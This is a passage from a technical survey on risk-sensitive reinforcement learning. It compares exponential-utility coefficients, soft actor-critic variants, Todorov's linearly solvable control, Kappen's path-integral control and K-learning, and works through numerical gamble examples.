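In a grid with a cliff, an agent with a transition β of 1 took the shortest path and occasionally fell. An agent with a β of −2 avoided the cliff entirely but took longer, and a risk-neutral agent took a path between these two and rarely fell. In a second test, the agent started in the middle of a square. The reward for leaving through the bottom edge increased towards the corners, up to 100, while leaving through the left or right side brought a penalty of 100. Agents with a transition β of 0.5 mostly left close to the corners, those at −0.5 stayed near the centre, and those at 0.01 mostly left somewhere between the two.

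Granados and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, adding random reward in part of each robot's track. This reward had mean zero and standard deviation 10, so only a risk-sensitive agent has a reason to avoid or seek that region. With a negative transition β, the method's agents learned to avoid it and got higher returns than agents trained with three other risk-averse methods. These tasks test the tilted rewards more than the tilted transitions, because all the added randomness is in the reward.

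The practical algorithm differs from the theory in two ways. Exact rounds of training never make the objective worse when the coefficient is positive, but a round can do so when the coefficient is negative, because the policy and the tilted model then push the objective in opposite directions. Granados and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty from the critic in the continuous tasks, because the penalty made training unstable and seemed to have no effect on the attitude to risk.

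In the 10/−10 gamble, the tilted chance of winning is 45% at a transition β of 0.1. Without the charge, the agent would value the gamble at −0.98 instead of −5.06. It would also start to prefer the gamble to the safe 2 at a transition β of 0.13 instead of 0.284. With a negative coefficient, dropping the charge makes the agent more pessimistic than the coefficient implies.

### Are random actions a substitute for caution?

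Soft actor-critic already has a reputation for robustness, so it may not need a separate risk coefficient. In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) compared risk-averse agents with no entropy bonus to risk-neutral agents with entropy bonuses of various sizes. They trained the agents under one set of conditions and tested them under others. In effect, they varied the transition β in the first group and the action β in the second.

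The task resembles running a small warehouse. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025), which reuses the setup, describes a 5 × 5 grid where items appear at random. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery. The test changes how likely items are to appear in each cell.

The risk-averse agents handled the changes better than ordinary soft actor-critic and did as well under the training conditions. Entropy bonuses made agents even more robust but reduced performance under the training conditions. In a weighted average of robustness and performance under the training conditions, risk aversion scored better if the latter had a weight of at least 37%. Altering the training data also worked well, but Enders and colleagues consider it less generally applicable.

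Randomness can therefore help when conditions change, but it does not protect against bad outcomes under known conditions. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for any temperature and any fraction of worst runs, there is a problem in which entropy regularisation lowers the average return over those runs by as much as we like. In the 10/−10 gamble, for example, an agent with an action β of 0.1 and a transition β of zero gambles 27% of the time, so the worst 5% of its runs average −10, whereas always playing safe would give 2.

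The algorithm of Enders and colleagues does not separate the coefficients completely. They put the entropy of the policy inside the exponential, whereas Ito and Kashima put the log-probability of the chosen action there. The entropy penalty does not cancel the differences between actions, so the agent treats its own randomness as risk. If the ferry always sails and always gives a reward of 2, there is no outside risk, and Ito and Kashima's courier takes it with probability 0.731 whatever the transition β. With the entropy inside the exponential, the probability is 0.776 when the action β is 1 and the transition β is −1. The derivation of Enders and colleagues also relies on approximations that hold when the transition β is close to zero and the discount factor is close to one.

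### Estimating an average of exponentials

Even with a nonzero transition β, an agent that learns values from one sampled next state at a time ends up risk-neutral, because it takes the logarithm before averaging. A few more samples only partly correct this, so the agent's attitude to risk also depends on the number of samples. At a transition β of 1, the true value of the 10/−10 gamble is 7.70, but an agent that averages exp(V) over sampled outcomes and then takes the logarithm gives an average estimate of −6.32 with two samples and 1.74 with ten.

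The agent can remove this bias by learning Z = exp(βₛQ) directly, but Z quickly goes outside the range a computer can store. The largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about exp(88.7). For a return of 200, Z is therefore too large to store at a transition β of 1 and rounds to zero at −1.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* shows the consequences on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. A network that learned Z directly found an optimal policy at only one of four transition β values (−1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1). CartPole is deterministic, so β should not have changed the best policy, and the failures were numerical.

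To address this, the paper has the network output log Z. The gradient of the squared error still contains the factor exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)), where x is the prediction and y the target. The method factors out the larger exponential, which leaves a number between −1 and 1, then rescales the exponential part across each batch and clips it. With these changes, the network found optimal policies at all four settings. The algorithm also beat an earlier exponential actor-critic on three robot tasks with noisy rewards. The paper warns that it may still be unstable in some settings.

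Using the Itakura–Saito divergence as the loss can also help. For positive numbers p and q, it is p/q − log(p/q) − 1. If p is the exponentiated target and q the exponentiated prediction, this is the loss from Extreme Q-learning. It depends only on the difference between target and prediction, so large returns cause no trouble as long as the prediction is close. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* proposes it as a direct replacement for the losses in existing algorithms, including the one from Enders and colleagues.

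Another approach replaces the log of the average with the KL formula for nature's choice of transition probabilities. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Expectation*) train a model q of the next state to use in this formula, and so avoid the unstable exponentials. The formula is exact only if q matches the tilted probabilities, but their training makes q match the real ones. They show that the critic then takes an ordinary average, plus a term for the entropy of the next state.

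For a risk-averse agent, this extra term has the wrong sign. The critic learns βₛ times the value and subtracts the entropy, so dividing by a negative βₛ turns the subtraction into a bonus. At a transition β of −0.1, the bonus for the 10/−10 gamble is 3.25, and the resulting value is −4.75 instead of −9.10. Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the error and report that their agents show different attitudes to risk, but this limiting critic can't account for the risk-averse ones.

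No loss function can make up for missing data. The earlier action gives 3 with probability 0.9999 and −9,000 otherwise. After 1,000 tries, there is a 90% chance that the agent has never seen the loss, in which case it estimates the action's value as 3 for any coefficient. The error in this estimate grows with the agent's aversion to risk. A risk-neutral agent's estimate is too high by only 0.90, but at a transition β of −1 the true value is about −8,991, so the estimate is too high by about 8,994.

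### Choosing the coefficient

As with a single β, the right transition β depends on the size of the rewards. Ito and Kashima found that learning failed on the pendulum when the transition β was more than 0.03 away from zero, and they note that this limit depends on the scale of the costs. A coefficient that works on one task therefore may not work on another.

A single task can also contain stakes of very different sizes. At a transition β of −0.0001, the action with the rare disaster is worth 1.54, so an agent that would otherwise prefer it to a safe 2 now chooses the safe option. The same coefficient changes the value of the 10/−10 gamble by only 0.002. At −0.001, the action with the disaster is worth −592, while the gamble's value has still hardly changed.

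With discounting, most of these actor-critics optimise the recursive objective described earlier instead of the exponential utility of the discounted return, because they keep the coefficient fixed at every step. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that, for any given policy, the difference between the two objectives shrinks at least in proportion to the coefficient as the coefficient approaches zero.

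Granados and colleagues set a budget for the KL divergence between the tilted and real probabilities, then adjust the coefficient automatically during training until the tilted model meets it. In the cliff grid, the coefficient converged to the same value from different starting values. KL divergence has no units, so the same budget works whether rewards are in cents or dollars.

The designer still has to choose the budget, but it is easier to interpret. A budget of 0.061 lets nature lower the chance of winning the 10/−10 gamble from 10% to 1.5%, or raise the chance of the disaster from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 66. The worst-case averages are −9.70 and about −133, so the agent takes both risks seriously.

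This requires a separate budget for each state and action. Granados and colleagues adjust one coefficient for the whole task, so the coefficient can still be too strong for large gambles and too weak for small ones. *DR-SAC* (2025) combines a soft policy with a worst case over transition probabilities. This would require a separate optimisation for every state and action, so the agent learns one shared function instead to save computation.

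## When is it right to treat chance like choice?

The optimistic agent goes wrong because it plans as if it could change the odds. If an agent really can change them, at a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the original odds, the same calculation gives the right answer. In the 10/−10 gamble at β = 1, such an agent makes winning all but certain and incurs a penalty of 2.30, which leaves 7.70. The optimistic backup gave the gamble the same value earlier, but that was 15.70 too high because the agent could not change the odds.

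### Agents that set the transition probabilities

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, built a class of problems on this idea, called linearly solvable problems. The agent has no list of actions. In each state it picks a distribution u(s′|s) over next states, and it pays for moving that distribution away from the passive transition probabilities P(s′|s), which describe what happens if it does nothing. It maximises

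E[ Σₜ r(sₜ) − (1/β) KL(u(·|sₜ)‖P(·|sₜ)) ]

(Todorov uses costs instead of rewards and sets β to 1.) The agent can't give any probability to a next state that P rules out, so it can't simply jump to its goal.

This is the one-step problem solved earlier, with next states in place of actions and P in place of the reference policy. Setting z(s) = exp(βV(s)), the solution is

u(s′|s) = P(s′|s) z(s′) / Σ P(s″|s) z(s″), with the sum over all next states s″

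z(s) = exp(βr(s)) Σ P(s′|s) z(s′), summed over next states s′

The first line is the formula for the tilted transition probabilities, but here the agent produces them. The second line is linear in z, although the equation for V is nonlinear.

In Todorov's smallest example, the agent receives a penalty of 1 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. The agent can bias the coin, and the best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. The courier took the bridge with the same probability at β = 1, because the default in that problem was also a fair coin and the options also differed by 1.

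The linear equation greatly reduces computation. With n states, we solve n linear equations once, whereas policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary problems, solves a system of that size for every policy it evaluates. Todorov used the linear method to approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, and it ran about five times faster than dynamic programming. On a task where a car has to climb a hill and park, it was about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration.

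Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, show that linearly solvable problems are equivalent to deterministic problems with an entropy bonus. Choosing a distribution over next states is the same as choosing at random among actions that each lead to one known state, so all the randomness comes from the agent. These problems therefore fit the earlier finding that the shared partition function is right when transitions are deterministic.

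Todorov also applies the method to ordinary problems, in which each action has fixed transition probabilities. He chooses passive probabilities and state costs that give each real action its correct cost, solves for the best u, and then takes the real action whose transition probabilities are closest to those under u. For a machine that wears out and needs repairs, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimal one, compared with 64% for a random policy.

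There are no error bounds for this conversion, and the 10/−10 gamble suggests why they would be hard to get. One valid conversion gives a u that wins 99.7% of the time, which neither real action can do. Which action is closer to u depends on how we measure similarity. The safe action is closer by KL(action‖u), at 5.7 against 15.7, but the gamble is closer by how much probability we would have to move, at 0.90 against 0.997.

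### When noise and control share a channel

Few real machines can choose their transition probabilities freely. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, found a more physical case where the same formula is exact. In one dimension, the state x moves according to

dx = (b(x,t) + u) dt + noise

where b is the drift without control, u is the control and the noise has variance ν per unit of time. Control costs ½Ru² per unit of time. There can also be costs for the states along the way and for the final state. The controller minimises the ordinary average of the total, so it is risk-neutral.

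Let J(x,t) be the lowest average cost achievable from x at time t, and write J′ and J″ for its first and second derivatives in x. Working backwards in time gives an equation for J with two terms that matter here. Choosing the best control, u = −J′/R, contributes −(J′)²/(2R), and the noise contributes ½νJ″. Now substitute J = −(1/β) log z:

−(J′)²/(2R) = −(z′/z)²/(2Rβ²)

½νJ″ = −(ν/2β)(z″/z) + (ν/2β)(z′/z)²

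The squared terms cancel if

1/β = Rν

The remaining equation is linear in z. Its solution is the average of exp(−β × cost) over uncontrolled runs, where "cost" excludes the cost of control. This method is called path-integral control because it averages over all possible paths.

An average of exponentials gives a risk-neutral answer here because the control really does change the transition probabilities, which the optimistic agent only imagined it could do, and the KL penalty for changing them equals the control cost. Over a short time h, the control shifts the next state by hu, while the noise has variance hν. The KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled next states is therefore hu²/(2ν). Multiplying by 1/β = Rν gives ½Ru²h, which is exactly the control cost.

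The remaining difference is that Todorov's agent can reshape the distribution of the next state, while this controller can only shift it. Dvijotham and Todorov report that the extra freedom makes no difference as the time step shrinks to zero.

Any single pair of R and ν satisfies the condition for some β, but we can then no longer choose β. Suppose an object is a distance x from its target, the controller has one unit of time, R and ν are both 1, and the final cost is half the squared distance.

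| β in the exponential | Initial speed towards the target |
|---|---|
| ½ | 2x/3 |
| 1 (matches the condition) | x/2 |
| 2 | x/3 |

The middle row is the risk-neutral optimum. At β = 2 the controller applies too little control, because its action is calculated as if the noise will contribute another x/3. In general, a mismatched β gives a controller whose transition β is β − 1/(Rν). This controller is risk-seeking if β is too large and risk-averse if β is too small.

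With more dimensions, the condition becomes restrictive. Noise can enter only where control does, and the penalty on control must be small in the directions where noise is strong. A boat whose engine pushes it forwards while the wind blows it sideways does not meet the condition. Todorov calls the matching restriction on linearly solvable problems a significant limitation, since it excludes disturbances that the controls can't produce. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still requires control and noise to act on the same state dimensions.

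Kappen's controller makes use of noise without overestimating it. In one example, a particle has to pass through one of two narrow slits, at −1 and +1. With T units of time left before it reaches them, the best control is

u = (1/T)[tanh(x/(νT)) − x]

With ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5, the controller steers back towards the middle at a speed of 0.13 when T = 2, but towards the slit at +1 at a speed of 0.52 when T = ½. Early on, the noise will probably carry the particle towards one slit or the other, so committing to one would waste effort. This controller responds to the noise after it occurs, whereas the optimistic agent commits to a gamble on the assumption that it will win.

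### Equal coefficients as a computational shortcut

A user may want the linear equation even if the agent can't control the environment's noise. As noted earlier, any problem has a linear equation if the action β and the transition β are equal, and the user can then estimate z by simulating runs of the reference policy. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out that graphics processors can run these simulations in parallel, fast enough for real-time control.

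The equation also lets us combine solutions. Suppose two tasks differ only in their final rewards, g₁ and g₂, and a third task has a final reward g with

exp(βg) = w₁exp(βg₁) + w₂exp(βg₂)

for positive weights w₁ and w₂. Then z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ in every state, so the third task needs no new solution. Its policy is a mixture of the other two, in which each has a share proportional to its term in that sum. Todorov had found this property in linearly solvable problems, and Bhole and colleagues extend it to problems with uncontrolled transitions.

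Suppose customer A pays the courier's usual rates, and customer B pays 3 for a late delivery and nothing otherwise. A combined contract gives both customers a weight of ½, at β = 1:

| | Customer A | Customer B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for late, early, stranded | 1, 4, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.43, 3.32, 0 |
| z at the bank | 15.26 | 10.54 | 12.90 |
| Probability of ferry | 0.911 | 0.047 | 0.558 |

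The combined z is the average of the other two. The combined pay is neither the sum nor the average of the two rates, so the property helps only with tasks that a user is willing to define this way. The property also fails for the soft Bellman equation, where the same mixing rule would give the ferry a probability of 0.269 instead of the correct 0.316.

Sampling can give inaccurate estimates because a few rare runs can dominate the average. In another problem with two slits, Kappen found that the estimated cost could still be off by about 6 with 100,000 unguided paths, because most paths hit the barrier. With 100 paths guided by an approximate solution, the largest error was about 0.1.

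The main drawback is that the user has to solve the risk-seeking problem. One way to reduce the risk-seeking is to repeat the conditioning described earlier with a small β. At β = 0.1, ten rounds nearly eliminated the 10/−10 gamble. A smaller β reduces risk-seeking further but requires more rounds, and how small it must be depends on the largest prize. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 is still worth 862 to this agent at β = 0.1.

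Another way is to use the shortcut only where it is exact. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *EVAL*, train neural networks to find the eigenvector that Arriojas and colleagues used. They restrict the method to deterministic transitions because, if transitions were random, its policy would be optimal only if the agent could also change their probabilities. On three classic control tasks, the method generally earned more reward than soft Q-learning and a standard deep Q-network.

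The restriction is easy to overlook in learning algorithms. Todorov's Z-learning updates its estimate after every step by

z(s) ← (1 − η)z(s) + η exp(βr(s)) z(s′)

where η is a small learning rate. In a linearly solvable grid world it learned faster than Q-learning. If the agent doesn't control the transitions, a version of the same update that averages over the reference policy's actions learns the optimistic values instead.

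### Chance and ignorance

An agent may be unsure about an outcome because the outcome is random, or because the agent doesn't yet know how the environment works. More data removes only the second kind of uncertainty.

Suppose an agent faces the 10/−10 gamble without knowing the chance of winning, and initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each probability p, the average reward is 20p − 10. An agent that is optimistic only about its ignorance calculates this average, then takes (1/β) log E[exp(β × average)] over its beliefs about p. An agent that is also optimistic about chance applies the exponential to the outcomes themselves. The table shows both valuations at β = 1 if the gamble wins exactly one time in ten.

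| Tries so far | Expected reward, given beliefs | Optimistic about ignorance | Optimistic about chance too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 7.00 | 9.31 |
| 10 | −6.67 | −3.15 | 8.21 |
| 100 | −7.84 | −7.64 | 7.77 |
| 1,000 | −7.98 | −7.97 | 7.71 |
| No limit | −8.00 | −8.00 | 7.70 |

Both agents initially prefer the gamble to a safe reward of 2. If the first three tries all lose, which happens 73% of the time, the valuation in the third column drops to 1.20 and the safe action looks better. The valuation in the last column never falls below 7.70, because more data makes that agent more certain of the odds, but it ignores them when valuing the gamble.

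Optimism about what the agent does not know is useful because it encourages the agent to explore, but Levine's correction does not provide it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that control as inference leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment, although the terms "posteriors" and "optimality" suggest that it is included. The usual algorithms replace unknown rewards with their expected values, so they treat an action that might be excellent the same as one the agent knows to be mediocre.

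Their example has N actions with fixed rewards. The first pays 1, the second pays either 2 or −2, with equal probability as far as the agent knows, and the rest pay slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once reveals its reward. Compared with always taking the first action, the agent gains 1 per round from that round on if the reward is 2, and loses 3 once if it is −2. Trying it is worthwhile on average if there are more than three rounds.

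The second action has an expected reward of 0, so a soft Bellman agent rarely tries it. With 100 actions, the agent chooses it with probability 0.4% at β = 1 and 0.007% at β = 5. If the agent instead averages the exponentiated reward over its beliefs about that action, these probabilities rise to 1.4% and 43%.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by regret, the total reward an agent loses by not knowing the best action from the start:

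| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows at least in proportion to N |

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts as if that environment were the real one. K-learning is a proposed fix for control as inference.

### K-learning

O'Donoghue, in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, derives K-learning from a risk-seeking exponential utility over beliefs. The value of an action is the certainty equivalent

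(1/β) log E[exp(βQ\*(s,a))]

where Q\* is the action's true optimal value and the average runs over the environments the agent considers possible. Each Q\* is already an average over chance. For a single decision where the agent's belief about Q\* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent is μ + βσ²/2. The variance here measures ignorance, so it shrinks as the agent learns.

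In longer problems this certainty equivalent is too hard to compute, so K-learning uses an upper bound, the K-value:

K(s,a) = expected reward + β(σ² + m²)/(2n) + Σ P̄(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βK(s,a))

Now σ bounds the noise in single rewards, m is the number of steps left after this one, n is how often the agent has tried the action (counted as 1 before the first try), and P̄ is its average estimate of the transition probabilities. This is the soft Bellman equation with an extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. It takes an ordinary average over next states, so the agent doesn't count on lucky transitions.

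The temperature 1/β shrinks with the number of episodes t. One schedule that O'Donoghue gives is

1/β = √[(σ² + L²)SA(1 + log t) / (4t log A)]

for problems with S states, A actions and L steps per episode. Between episodes 100 and 10,000, β rises by a factor of 7.4. If the agent tries an action regularly, n rises by a factor of about 100 over the same period, so the bonus for that action falls to about a fourteenth of its size. For an action that the agent has neglected, the bonus rises 7.4 times, which eventually makes the agent try it again. Raising β made optimism about chance worse without limit, but here the data accumulates faster than β grows.

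O'Donoghue proves that the expected regret after T steps is at most

2√[(σ² + L²)LSAT log A (1 + log(T/L))]

The bound grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per step goes to zero. By contrast, an agent that is optimistic about chance and always takes the 10/−10 gamble loses 10 per decision forever. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound matches the best one known for Thompson sampling.

Both papers test K-learning on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. The only substantial reward is in the bottom right corner, and each move to the right carries a small penalty, so the agent is penalised repeatedly before it can discover the reward. Soft Q-learning failed on every grid deeper than 14 rows within 100,000 episodes, while K-learning and Thompson sampling did far better on deep grids. On one 50-row grid, K-learning was collecting the reward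 consistently by episode 1,000, but soft Q-learning had not yet got halfway across. O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern with small neural networks.

These experiments show the value of optimism about what the agent doesn't know, but they barely test whether K-learning keeps it separate from optimism about chance, because every move in DeepSea has a deterministic outcome. The evidence for that separation is mathematical. O'Donoghue and colleagues also acknowledge that soft methods do very well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

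The regret bound also assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much reward the agent can lose through one mistake. Without such a limit, optimism about what the agent doesn't know can be as dangerous as optimism about chance. If the unknown action gave a reward of either 2 or −1,000, the agent would value it at 1.31 at β = 1 and still prefer it to a certain reward of 1. An agent that has only one try, or that must learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, can't use what it would discover, so it has no reason to be optimistic.

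### Optimism in the search for a plan

Even when a planner has a perfect model, the best trajectory may still be unknown. Watson and Peters, in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, study a method for finding it called input inference for control. The method treats a desired trajectory as if it had been observed and infers the controls that would have produced it, improving the estimate over many iterations. A coefficient α converts costs into probabilities and acts much like a positive β. The method adjusts α automatically, so its degree of risk-seeking changes during the search.

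Because α must be positive, the method can only be risk-seeking, and it approaches risk neutrality as α goes to zero. Watson and Peters say that people seldom want a risk-seeking controller, but they argue that risk-seeking helps the search by pulling it greedily towards the desired trajectory. This optimism does little harm while the planner is only working with its model, though some of it can remain in the finished controller.

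Their experiments give only indirect support for this argument. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the method generally matched or beat three established planners. But its best results came from a version that ignored the noise during planning, so it had no chance outcomes to be optimistic about. Watson and Peters suspect that their approximate inference is less accurate when it has to include noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether the risk-seeking helped.
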